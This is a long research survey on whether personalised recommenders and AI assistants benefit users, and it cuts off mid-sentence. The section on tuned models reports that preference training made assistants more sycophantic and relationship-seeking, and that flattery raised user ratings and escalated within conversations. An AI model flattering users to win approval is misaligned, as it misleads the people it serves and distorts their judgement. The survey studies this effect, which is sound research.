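The simulation depends on hotels finding the most profitable new prices. Real hotels also sell through other sites and their own front desks, so one site's ranking may influence their prices less. The exact loss is uncertain, but any estimate of surplus that holds prices fixed may have the wrong sign for a whole market.

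A platform could offset some of this by ranking cheaper products higher. Greminger (2022) finds that cheap products, and those with high utility for shoppers, gain the most demand when they move up a ranking. Moving them up would probably increase sales and help shoppers, but the platform might not want to do it because it could reduce its revenue.

### How much Netflix's recommender adds

Netflix subscribers pay nothing extra for each title, so researchers cannot use prices to measure how much they value each one. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how much people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender. It uses 35 days of viewing by about 2 million Americans, who could choose from some 7,000 titles.

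Their model gives each title a score for each person:

Vᵢⱼ = aᵢ · bⱼ + βⱼ

The dot product measures how well title j suits user i, as in matrix factorisation, except that a neural network works out aᵢ from everything the user has watched so far. The bonus βⱼ applies only if Netflix recommends the title, and it depends on where on the page the title appears. The probability that the user watches title j that day is

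P(i watches j) = exp(Vᵢⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(Vᵢₖ))

where the 1 in the denominator stands for not watching Netflix at all.

The effect of Netflix's recommendations is hard to measure because Netflix recommends films to people who would probably like them anyway. If fans of Scandinavian crime dramas are shown more of them and watch more, the recommendations may have contributed little. But the recommender also shows some titles at random to gather data, so two people with the same history can see different pages. The difference in what they watch shows how much the recommendations increase viewing.

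Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix made certain kinds of title more prominent, with about a million people in each of eight groups. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles correlated at 0.86 with the actual shifts. They then simulated three replacements for the recommender.

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
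|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Replacing personalised recommendations with a popularity ranking would reduce engagement by 12%. Basic matrix factorisation, similar to what Netflix used ten years earlier, would avoid about two-thirds of that loss. Newer methods account for the remaining third, though Zielnicki and colleagues didn't tune the older method, so it might do somewhat better than they estimate. On the other hand, subscribers might come to trust a worse recommender less, which would make the losses larger.

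#### Good targeting and mere exposure

A recommended title could do well because the recommender showed it to the right people or because any title does better near the top of the page. Zielnicki and colleagues separate these effects by estimating how likely people are to watch a title with and without a recommendation. The numbers below are invented but roughly match their average results.

| Chance of watching a title on a given day, per 1,000 people | Not recommended | Recommended |
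|---|---|---|
| Average users | 1 | 3 |
| Users the recommender would pick | 16 | 30 |

The gap in viewing between picked users who get the recommendation and average users who don't is 29. Selection accounts for 15 of this, because picked users were already more likely to watch. Exposure accounts for 2, which is how much the recommendation would increase an average user's viewing. Targeting accounts for the remaining 12, which is the additional response from people the title suits. In the actual data, selection accounts for 51.3% of the gap, exposure for 6.8% and targeting for 41.9%.

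In the example, the recommendation causes only 14 of the 30 viewings. Some of those 14 people would have watched something else on Netflix that evening, which is one reason total engagement falls by just 16% when all the recommendations are random. Targeting helps moderately popular titles most, which also gained viewers in the later Netflix experiment by Aridor and colleagues.

#### Why this is not yet a measure of welfare

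Engagement in this study means the chance that a person watches anything for a minimum time on a given day. It doesn't change if a recommendation leads someone to a wonderful film instead of a dull one, but it goes up if a recommendation keeps someone on the sofa who had meant to go for a run. The 12% could therefore be too low or too high as a measure of what subscribers gain.

In models of this kind, a user's expected utility equals −ln(1 − engagement) plus a constant, so the two always rise together. This treats the recommendation bonus as a real benefit to the viewer, which it is if a recommendation tells her about a film she will enjoy, but not if the film is merely placed where a tired person will press play. The model uses a single bonus for both cases, so Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about users' welfare. They do expect better retention to reflect some benefit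 to subscribers, who can cancel if the service isn't worth the fee.

### Reading more and learning more

Increased use is easier to defend as a benefit when an app teaches children to read. Freadom, an Indian app for children learning English, offers short illustrated stories, and its editors originally chose the same stories for every child in a grade. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 7,750 children in which collaborative filtering chose the stories in one section of the app. Use of that section rose by 60%, and use of the whole app by 14%.

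Together, the two figures hint at whether children simply moved from one section to another. If the section originally made up 23% of all use, its 60% rise would account for the whole 14% rise in overall use. If it made up more, some of its rise must have replaced reading elsewhere in the app. The 14% is therefore the better measure of how much more the children read.

After the trial, Freadom gave personalised stories to users who passed an eligibility threshold, and the researchers compared children just above it with those just below. Over five months, the estimated effect was 2.5 times as large as in the trial. But children gained most in their first weeks with personalised stories, and less later as they ran out of stories that suited them well. At that point, adding new stories would probably help more than improving the algorithm.

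The trial measured use of the app, not reading skill. Freadom shows three to five comprehension questions after a story, but children can skip them, according to *Digital interventions and habit formation in educational technology* (2023). Scores on those questions could not show whether the recommendations improved reading, because children in the two groups read different stories and chose whether to answer. Reading more stories probably helps a child who is learning English, but a recommender that maximises use could also keep suggesting stories that are too easy for her.

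The online algebra platform Math Nation allows a stricter test because its students take exams. Chakraborty, Roy and colleagues (2021) used exam scores to study its recommender in *The effects of a personalized recommendation system on students’ high-stakes achievement scores*. After a short quiz, the recommender might suggest a new video, the same topic with a different tutor, part of a video to watch again, or the next lesson in the usual order. It chose using the quiz score and an estimate of how engaged the student was.

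In *A novel video recommendation system for algebra*, Leite, Roy and colleagues (2022) evaluated the recommender in a large field experiment that ran before and after schools closed because of COVID-19. The recommendations seemed to help students learn while schools were operating normally, but the effect disappeared once they closed, which a count of videos watched would not have revealed. Perhaps the videos worked only alongside a teacher, or perhaps the pandemic disrupted everything else so much that a better choice of video made no difference. Leite, Kuang and colleagues (2022) describe the earlier research as showing a positive effect on achievement, but suspected that the benefit depended on the student and the school.

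### Better choices, less self-knowledge

Even a recommender that picks well may leave people worse at choosing for themselves. Rafieian and Zuo's *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning* compares a film viewer who always takes the recommender's suggestion with one who chooses alone, tries different films and gradually learns what she likes.

A viewer's regret is the difference between the rating she would give the best film available and the rating she would give the one she chose. If she would give the best film five stars and her choice three and a half, her regret is 1.5. Someone who chooses alone can't see everything that matters before the film starts, such as whether the ending works. Even if she knows her own tastes perfectly, she will keep making some mistakes, so her total regret grows at least in proportion to the number of films she watches. The recommender learns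 about those hidden features from other viewers' ratings, so its mistakes become rarer over time and the benefit of following it keeps growing.

Rafieian and Zuo tested a matrix factorisation recommender on film ratings from the website MovieLens. They picked people who had rated many films and set aside 20 of each person's rated films, so the researchers knew which of these the person liked best. The recommender soon made better choices than a simulated viewer who already knew their own tastes. On this evidence, relying on a recommender can be sensible and need not be a sign of laziness or weak willpower.

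They then asked how well each viewer would choose if the recommender disappeared, which they call counterfactual regret. The viewer who had always followed the recommender did worse than the one who had chosen alone, because she had explored less and knew less about her own tastes. A person whose recommender always finds her good thrillers may never learn that she would also like musicals.

A viewer who keeps a good recommender for life may never need to know why she likes what she likes. That knowledge matters more if she changes services, or if the company starts promoting whatever earns it the most. Without it, she would be less able to tell that the suggestions had got worse or to choose for herself.

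Making the recommender unavailable at random for a small share of choices let viewers learn almost as much as those who always chose alone, and they lost only a little welfare. This is promising, but both kinds of viewer follow a mathematical rule for learning, and the ratings come from unusually keen film fans. Real people might use an evening without recommendations to try a new genre, or they might rewatch something familiar.

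### Where the gains are clearest

Personalisation has more to offer when people's tastes differ. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) analyses this with a number ρ, the weight of personal fit in how much someone values an item. The rest of the weight, 1 − ρ, goes to quality, on which everyone agrees. If a public ranking measures quality perfectly, picking the best of n items gains a person roughly

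(1 − ρ) σ √(2 ln n)

where σ is how much quality varies. If fit varies as much as quality and a recommender can measure both perfectly, it gains her

√((1 − ρ)² + ρ²) σ √(2 ln n)

When ρ is 0.2, the personalised choice is only about 3% better than the public ranking's choice. It is 41% better when ρ is 0.5, and about four times as good when ρ is 0.8. A list of the most reliable fridges may therefore suit nearly everybody, but a list of the best novels won't.

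Personalised recommendations also have an advantage over public rankings when supply is limited. If a hundred people each want a different room out of a hundred, directing each person to the room they want benefits all of them. A public ranking sends everyone after the same top-ranked room, so it changes who gets that room without raising the average benefit. However, Kaye's simulations show that the owners of well-matched rooms may keep the benefit of personalisation for themselves.

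One might also expect clearer gains where people pay for an item, can judge it and can return it than where a company sells their attention to advertisers. Wayfair fits this expectation, since customers can judge a chair once they have it and returns cost the company money, so both lose from a bad match. X, which sells advertising, also fits, since its algorithm increased use without any detectable effect on users' wellbeing.

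Hotels don't fit this pattern well, because sellers can take back the traveller's gains by raising the price she pays. Paying protects her only if there is enough competition to keep prices down. Netflix fits it partly. Its subscribers can abandon a bad film after ten minutes, and the company needs them to renew, but the study of its recommender measured only whether they watched. Learning apps are even harder for users to judge, because a child knows whether she enjoyed a story but not whether it improved her English.

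Shops also produce better evidence because they record prices, purchases and returns, while feeds record mostly attention. None of these studies measured welfare the same way in a shop and a feed, so the gains are clearer in shops but not necessarily larger.

Returns matter for another reason, which Uğurel and Yabe raise about recommendations for places to go. A shopper can often get her money back, but someone who drives across town to a disappointing restaurant can't recover the evening. They propose that a recommender should suggest an outing only if

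P(V − C + ε ≥ 0) ≥ threshold

where V is the expected enjoyment, C is the cost of getting there in time and money, and ε covers everything the recommender can't predict. If nothing passes, it makes no suggestion and leaves the choice to the user. They developed the rule for travel and tested it only in simulation, but time spent on a feed is just as impossible to return, and feeds rarely decide that they have nothing worth showing.

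## Whether personalised assistants serve their users better

People don't buy or return individual answers from an assistant, so researchers measure how much the answers help by asking people which they prefer or testing how people do afterwards. In blind comparisons, people slightly prefer a model tuned to them personally to one tuned on everybody's preferences. But trials lasting days or weeks haven't found that memory makes advice more useful or improves people's wellbeing. The best evidence of a lasting benefit comes from a programming course where the chatbot wasn't tailored to individual students.

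### Four models compared blind

In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries described themselves, wrote down how they wanted an AI to behave, and rated replies from 21 language models. Two years later, in September 2025, 530 of them from 52 countries returned for an experiment by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.
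- The pooled model was the same one after further training on everybody's ratings from 2023.
- The individual model had the same training, except that it also learned who had given each rating.
- The prompted model was Llama 3.1 8B or its larger 70B version, with a description of the user in its prompt. Half of these descriptions contained only facts such as age and job. The other half added a profile that GPT-4o had written from the person's earlier conversations and ratings.

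The prompted model is closest to how commercial assistants use memory. But comparing the individual and pooled models best isolates the effect of personalisation, because they differ mainly in whether the model has information about who is asking.

#### How the individual model learned

The training method, P-DPO, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt x, where user u preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂. For each pair, it calculates how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer:

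m(u) = β log [π(y₁ | x, u) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x, u) / π₀(y₂ | x)]

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y | x, u) is the probability that the model in training gives it when user u is asking. The first fraction is above 1 if training has made the preferred answer more likely, and the second is above 1 if it has made the rejected answer more likely. β controls how far the model moves from the original. When β is large, even a small shift produces a large m, so moving further gains less.

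Training then adjusts the model to reduce the average of

loss = −[α log σ(m(u)) + (1 − α) log σ(m(u₀))]

The function σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns m into a number between 0 and 1 that rises with m. The symbol u₀ stands for a generic user, so the second term trains the model to answer well for people it has no record of. The number α, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between the two terms.

For example, suppose β = 1, α = 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of Maria's preferred answer and halved that of the one she rejected. Then m is log 4 and σ is 0.8 for Maria. If nothing has changed for the generic user, m is 0 and σ is 0.5 for that user. Training has then reduced the loss from 0.69 to 0.46.

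The model identifies Maria by ten "soft tokens", which are lists of numbers placed before her prompt where words would normally go. The tokens are a weighted mixture of components that all users share, so training has to find only the weights for each person, much as matrix factorisation finds a vector for each viewer. The pooled model used the same pairs and the ordinary version of the method, which has no u and only one term.

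#### What people chose

Participants held conversations on a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they typed an opening message, saw replies from four models side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, rated them, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, although they did not actually pay.

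| Model | Favourite after the first reply | Rating compared with the generic model (points out of 100) | Weekly price compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Tuning on individual preferences raised ratings by only 1.46 points more than tuning on pooled ones. Three-quarters of the individually tuned model's advantage over the generic model came from training on what people in general liked. The gap in first choices between the two tuned models was borderline statistically significant, and people's rankings of the two after the full conversations did not reliably differ.

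People may want much the same things from an assistant. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may adapt to individuals indirectly, because people with different tastes ask about different subjects. The personal records were short too, with about 46 ratings per person in the original dataset. The age of the records was probably less of a problem, since 92% of participants agreed that the wishes they wrote in 2023 still applied. A longer record might produce a larger gain, but the experiment can't show how much larger.

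The prompted model did worse than the generic model, which knew nothing about the user, but this is weak evidence about memory in a leading commercial assistant because the prompts were simple and the models small. The prompted model's first replies were also shorter, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the tuned ones, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that people would pick a reply by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, people were no longer reliably less likely to choose the prompted model than the generic one, while the individual model kept its advantage.

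Participants also picked the reply that seemed most personalised to them. These choices ranked the four models in the same order as participants' preferences did, with the generic model above the one that had a description of the user in its prompt. In 79.4% of trials, the reply that seemed most personal was also the favourite. People may be calling a reply personal because they like it, which would make their impression a poor measure of whether the assistant used information about them.

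Participants' behaviour was a poor guide to their preferences. The model a participant spoke to first, or wrote the most to, matched their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### What the tuned models learned to do

GPT-5.4 scored the models' replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. Tuning raised the scores for sycophancy by 0.50, specificity by 0.46, and relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) by 0.63. Among replies of similar length that matched on the other traits, each extra point was associated with an increase in people's ratings of 4.88 points for specificity, 2.25 for sycophancy, and 1.11 for relationship-seeking.

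Multiplying the changes by these figures gives a rough estimate of what people were responding to. Greater specificity would account for about 2.2 rating points, and greater sycophancy for about 1.1. Most of the improvement therefore probably didn't come from flattery, but flattery contributed nearly as much as the 1.46 points that came from knowing who the user was.

Tuning made both kinds of model more sycophantic, so a model can learn sycophancy without personal information. Agreement also tended to escalate within a conversation. When a user became more agreeable, the model's next reply was more sycophantic, and this in turn predicted a more agreeable user.

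#### Asking people or drawing conclusions about them

The participants found it more acceptable for an assistant to learn about them through active methods, such as having them state preferences or rate answers, than through passive methods, in which the system infers what people want from their demographics, chat history or psychology. On a scale of 0 to 100, active methods averaged 74.2 for acceptability and passive methods averaged 52.5. People thought chat history was useful but felt it gave them less autonomy. Chat history is also the main source of the notes that commercial assistants write without being asked.

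People who customise an assistant often say they benefit. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, surveyed 169 people who had done so, for example with standing instructions. Many described better support and a stronger sense of control and ownership, and some had set up their assistant to push back rather than flatter them. But the study had no comparison group, and people who customise an assistant probably expect to gain from it. The researchers also warn of "pseudo-autonomy", in which choosing an assistant's personality gives people the illusion of controlling a system that a company still runs.

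### Why simulated users are a poor substitute

Researchers often test personalisation on simulated users, language models playing a person from a written profile, because experiments with real people are slow and expensive. Kirk and colleagues checked this practice by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in the role of each participant. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations, and in the other, after holding its own.

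The simulated users reproduced the overall result well. Those that held their own conversations put the four models in the same order as people did, and those that read the real conversations only swapped the top two. Matching individuals was much harder. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Four models make six pairs, so if a person and their simulated double agree on the order of C pairs and disagree on D,

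τ = (C − D) / 6

A value of 1 means complete agreement, and random rankings average 0. For comparison, the researchers checked how well people's rankings matched their own ratings of the same conversations.

| Compared with a person's ranking | τ | Pairs in the same order, roughly | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 4.7 of 6 | 68.8% |
| Simulated user who read the real conversations | 0.22 | 3.7 of 6 | 40.1% |
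| Simulated user who held its own conversations | 0.11 | 3.3 of 6 | 32.3% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 3 of 6 | 25% |

A simulated user that talks to the models itself is only slightly better than chance at predicting which model its human counterpart would like best. Some of its choices depended only on the order in which the models appeared. It ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last in only 7.2%, while real people slightly preferred the last.

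Simulated users also wrote polished prose about remote work and universal basic income, while real people wrote in fragments and brought up abortion and immigration. On a ten-point scale of sycophancy towards the assistant, simulated users averaged 3.41 and people 1.18. When a real person became more sycophantic, the model did too in its next reply, but when a simulated user did, the model became less sycophantic. A developer who tested only on simulated users could therefore miss this escalation.

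This weakens much of the published evidence for personalisation, because an average doesn't show whether a method suits particular people. The test can also be circular, because a simulated user that works from a profile may approve of any answer that repeats the profile. GPT-4o repeated details from its profiles much more than people did. This may be why suggestions from the research assistant MyScholarQA did so much better in automated tests than with its first real users. The same doubt applies to evidence against personalisation, since many of the benchmarks that found distorted answers also used invented people.

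GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers gave it only a profile, so better simulations are possible. Simulations can also help train assistants. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, used simulated people to train one that offers reminders and suggestions unprompted, then tried it on 34 real people. Participants more often preferred its personalised replies to those of the baselines, and their reported satisfaction, trust and comfort rose over several sessions. The preference is modest evidence in the assistant's favour. The rise in ratings is harder to interpret, because people can warm to an assistant that isn't learning anything about them.

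### Five days of relationship advice

A Google DeepMind trial shows how strong this familiarity effect can be. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. In the control group, the chatbot started afresh each day. In the memory group, it received a summary of the earlier conversations. In the survey group, it received a description of the user that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from the user's answers to a long questionnaire about their life and personality.

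People found both personalised chatbots much more personal than the control, by 0.67 standard deviations for the one with memory and 0.79 for the one with the survey. But they didn't feel closer to them or find them more useful or competent. Personalisation also didn't raise self-efficacy, people's confidence that they can deal with what comes up. Ratings of closeness, usefulness and competence rose over the five days in all three groups, so without the control group, researchers could easily have attributed the rise to personalisation.

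The trial can't rule out small benefits. The researchers aimed for about 380 people per group, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but got about 330. A large benefit is unlikely, however, because the estimated differences from the control group in closeness and self-efficacy were all below 0.1.

#### Why people took less advice on the first day

After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that advice may feel intrusive when a chatbot seems to know too much too soon.

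That can't be the whole explanation, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Unlike the control chatbot, both personalised chatbots had instructions on how to tailor their answers, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these may explain the difference. The instructions seem the likelier cause, since the drop was almost as large in the memory group as in the survey group. Over the next four sessions, the survey group closed roughly half of the gap.

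People who take less advice aren't necessarily worse off. The researchers measured whether people were willing to follow the chatbot's suggestions, not whether the suggestions were good. Someone who reconsiders advice about her marriage before acting on it may be better off.

#### What memory changed

Memory may have led people to reveal more about themselves. The number of personal details in messages grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, although the memory group didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate. People in the memory group gave an average of 3.34 details, compared with 3.04 in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. If the effect is real, people give more personal information to an assistant with memory without noticing.

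The control and memory groups also ended the week less comfortable asking other people for advice than they started it. The survey group did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts, though only the difference for experts was statistically reliable. Akbulut and colleagues think remembering the previous day's conversation may make a chatbot seem more like a person, and so more like a replacement for one. This is speculative, and the control chatbot, which remembered nothing, had the same effect on comfort.

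### Four weeks with a friendlier assistant

A four-week trial had much the same result as the five-day one, which may have been too short to show a benefit from memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday. They randomly assigned whether the model could draw on a person's earlier chats, and whether the conversations were about personal matters or politics. They also made the model warmer or colder by adding an adjustable pattern to its internal activity.

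Participants could tell whether the assistant remembered them, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it had access to their earlier chats and 33.0 when it didn't. Access made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it, or to their emotional and social health. But it made them see the assistant as slightly more like a friend, by 3 points out of 100, and AI as more conscious, by 4.5 points.

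People could mistake a warm manner for personalisation. Even when the assistant had no access to earlier chats, the relationship-seeking versions seemed 13.2 points more personalised. In the first session, relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the month, people felt sadder when conversations with the warmer versions ended, by 6 points on average, and more of them intended to seek AI companionship in future, but their emotional and social health was no better.

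These findings suggest that the tuned models in PRISM-X might have lost some of their 4 to 6 point advantage after a month. Those models had become more relationship-seeking, and people judged them in a single sitting, when this trait is most attractive.

### Exams, lessons and long projects

Memory may help least in short conversations about relationships or politics, since someone who wants help with a quarrel will describe it anyway. Supporters of personalisation can reasonably expect it to help more when users would otherwise have to repeat a lot of background, or when a good explanation depends on what the user already knows.

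*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it helps to tailor explanations to a user's expertise. Thirteen users of a business software product answered two timed sets of exam questions about it, with an AI assistant to help. For one set, the assistant tailored its answers, giving novices examples and step-by-step directions and experts short, technical answers. On questions where people used the assistant, the average score was 62.0% with tailoring and 58.1% without. With eight questions in each set, that difference is less than a third of a question per person. Novices and experts improved, while people in between did worse, but each group had only four or five members.

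Participants found the tailored assistant a little more helpful (3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.84) and felt less rushed, but they also reported more mental effort and frustration. The assistant adapted to how much they knew but not to the ten-minute time limit, and its answers to novices were longer and took more time to arrive. When four of the novices later compared answers without time pressure, they found the tailored ones more helpful 78.6% of the time.

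The researchers had told the assistant how experienced each person was. Inferring this from their messages would probably have led to errors, because novices tended to copy the wording of the exam questions, which made their messages longer and fuller of jargon than those of the experts.

The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei from January to June 2025. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot tutor. Half worked through practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of the next problem based on each student's mastery of the topic and speed of learning. It estimated both from the student's chats and changes to their code.

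At the end, the students sat a written exam with no devices. Among the 770 students analysed, those with personalised practice scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, which would move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Chung and colleagues equate the average gain to six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion depends on how much students normally learn in a year, which varies widely between school systems.

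Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the personalised group spent more time on them and asked the chatbot more productive questions. The extra engagement seems to have been good for the students, which the researchers could tell by testing what they had learned. But the researchers personalised the order of the problems, so the system worked like a recommender that chooses exercises. The result supports adapting lessons to a student, but it doesn't show that a chatbot should remember them.

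Long coding projects are a better test of memory, since programmers return to the same work for weeks and don't want to keep explaining their conventions. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 132 people build two pieces of software with an AI agent, in two sessions each. One group had automatic memory, another kept a file of standing instructions, and a third used a system in which the agent proposed notes and the user approved them, edited them or restricted them to a project. The third group performed best and reported no heavier workload, despite doing more checking. All three groups had some form of memory, so the experiment shows that the kind of memory matters, but not how much having memory helped.

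Stronger models may also need such help less. In a test of coding agents without human users, *REM* (2026) found that notes from earlier tasks helped mid-level models but lowered the success rate of the strongest ones by several points. But those notes recorded past work rather than a person's preferences, and even a strong model can't infer that a team writes its dates in the Japanese order.

Personalisation could plausibly make assistants more accessible, but there is less evidence for this. Someone who types with difficulty, or who needs every answer in short sentences for a screen reader, would save effort each time the assistant remembered their needs. A quarter of the participants in DeepMind's trial reported a long-term health condition or disability, but the main results don't show whether they benefited more than the others. A trial for this group would need to measure how much less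 they have to type, correct and repeat when the assistant has memory. Asking how close they feel to the chatbot wouldn't measure that.

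## What user controls and legal limits can repair

The obvious remedies for poor personalisation are to let people correct a wrong profile, choose an alternative to a ranking that serves the operator, or answer a question when the system would otherwise guess. Researchers have tried several such remedies, mostly in small or short experiments, and legislators have made some compulsory.

### Correcting the profile

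If a recommender shows a user what it has inferred about her, she can fix its mistakes. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, tested this with political news. They asked 102 American adults in late 2021 to describe their views on 11 topics, such as taxes and abortion, and their interest in each. The participants then voted 30 articles up or down, which took about an hour. Half also had a page of sliders, which opened automatically after every five articles. The sliders showed how much the system favoured each topic and which political side it favoured on that topic, and participants could move any of them.

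The recommender scored each article by

score = 0.4 × predicted chance of an up-vote + 0.6 × match with the profile

Votes changed only the first term. People with sliders could also change the profile, which had more weight.

Every article had a political rating from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right). The researchers measured extremeness as the average distance from 0 among the 200 highest-ranked articles, and diversity as

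−Σₗ pₗ log pₗ / log 5

where pₗ is the share of those articles with rating l. A feed split evenly between −2 and 2 has an extremeness of 2 and a diversity of 0.43. A feed of nothing but centrist articles scores 0 on both.

| Change over the session | With sliders | Without sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Extremeness, everyone | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Extremeness, feeds that started low | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Extremeness, feeds that started in the middle | −0.43 | −0.12 |
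| Extremeness, feeds that started high | −0.40 | −0.01 |
| Diversity, everyone | −0.17 | −0.16 |

The sliders gave people more control over their feeds. Most people used them to move towards the centre, and some to move away from it. Diversity fell about equally in both groups. The three comparisons by starting point cover only 34 people each, and none of the differences between the two groups would meet the researchers' stricter significance threshold, which accounts for testing four hypotheses per measure.

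Liu and colleagues also conclude that the sliders made people more aware of filter bubbles, but the best evidence of this comes from the group without sliders. Those participants agreed that they had seen diverse views, then agreed much less after seeing a chart of the articles' actual ratings. The two groups thought their news was equally diverse, although the people with sliders had seen similar information throughout. They felt better informed about how recommenders work, but enjoyed the system less.

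An assistant's notes are easier to correct than a recommender's numbers because they are in words. ChatGPT users can delete saved memories or switch memory off. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains that European and Californian law both give people a right to correct inaccurate personal data. In California, this right covers inferences that a company uses to profile someone. The paper gives the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The assistant might conclude that the user is no longer allergic. She can have the note corrected, but only if she finds it, and most of the memories that Dash and colleagues studied were ones ChatGPT had stored without being asked. In MemoSync, users approve notes before the software stores them, which catches such mistakes earlier.

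### Choosing the algorithm

An accurate profile doesn't help users if the operator uses it to rank items for its own benefit. Some reformers therefore want platforms to let users choose between recommenders, possibly from other companies. The social network Bluesky already lets people subscribe to different feeds. But choice protects users only if they can tell which recommender serves them best.

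Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this with 284 Americans, who chose from ranked lists of lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. With lotteries, unlike real products, a researcher can measure a person's attitude to risk and calculate what each option is worth to them. One algorithm ranked lotteries by that value. The other, which represented a self-interested platform, also favoured lotteries that cost less to provide. For example, a cautious person might value a guaranteed $5 as much as a gamble that pays $6.50 on average. The platform's algorithm would rank the guaranteed $5 first because it is $1.50 cheaper.

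Participants made ten choices with each algorithm, labelled only "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2". With the platform's algorithm, they chose lotteries worth $0.57 less to them on average than with the better one. They took the top item 21.3% of the time with the platform's algorithm and 44.6% with the better one, so they responded to the difference in quality.

They then received $1 and could spend some of it to raise the probability of getting one algorithm for the last ten choices, at two cents per percentage point. On average, they spent a net 14 cents on the better algorithm, which raised its probability from 50% to 57%. The amount people paid was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers.

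The experiment supports this less strongly than it seems to. The bonus depended on at most one of the last ten choices, so by Schleef's own calculation, the better algorithm was never worth its price in money. Even someone who always recognised it could sensibly have refused to pay. Participants were also not told what either algorithm was for. People might choose better if the algorithms were free and clearly described, although real products are much harder to compare than lotteries.

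### Asking before inferring

An assistant that is unsure what someone wants can ask, and participants in PRISM-X found this more acceptable than having it draw conclusions about them. But questions take time. If an assistant's guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess wastes time L and a question takes time c, asking saves time on average when

(1 − p)L > c

Suppose an assistant estimates an 80% chance that a user wants a short answer. A wrong guess would waste three minutes of her time, and answering a question would take her 20 seconds. Guessing would waste 36 seconds on average, so the assistant should ask. If the estimate were 95%, guessing would waste only 9 seconds on average, so it should guess. This comparison works only if the assistant's estimates are accurate. Litvak and Liu found that models asked more questions when their notes listed what was unknown, so adding such a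 list is an easy way to help.

Social media companies have begun to accept requests in ordinary language. In December 2025, Instagram began showing users the topics it had inferred they liked in Reels, its short videos, and letting them type in others. On Threads, which Meta also owns, people can ask to see more or less of something by writing a post that begins "Dear Algo". How well such controls work may depend heavily on how the platform asks for preferences, since people preferred feeds based on interviews to a baseline feed, but barely preferred feeds based on a structured form.

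Platforms rarely publish how many people use these controls. About a quarter of participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment already used X's chronological feed, but choosing a ready-made feed is easier than describing one's interests.

Some users also deliberately engage with posts, or avoid them, to affect what other people see. In a survey of 100 users reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 had done this. Fedorova and colleagues prove that it can help people with unusual tastes. A recommender with limited data may learn only what the majority likes. If enough majority users engage with a niche item, the recommender can start to detect the minority's tastes and serve those people better. There must be enough of this engagement to reveal the minority's tastes, but not so much that the recommender infers that the helpers like the item themselves.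 Users also need a good deal of coordination to achieve what a setting could do.

### Combining personalisation with editors' judgement

A newspaper may want everyone to see an important story, including people who wouldn't choose it. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise at Aftenposten, a large Norwegian newspaper. Editors place the first four articles on the front page and a few others further down, and decide which articles can fill the remaining positions. An algorithm ranks those articles by popularity, by recency (which includes the journalists' rating of a story's importance) and by how often people click on them.

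For 34 days from November 2023, about 58,000 subscribers saw either that ranking or one with a personal element:

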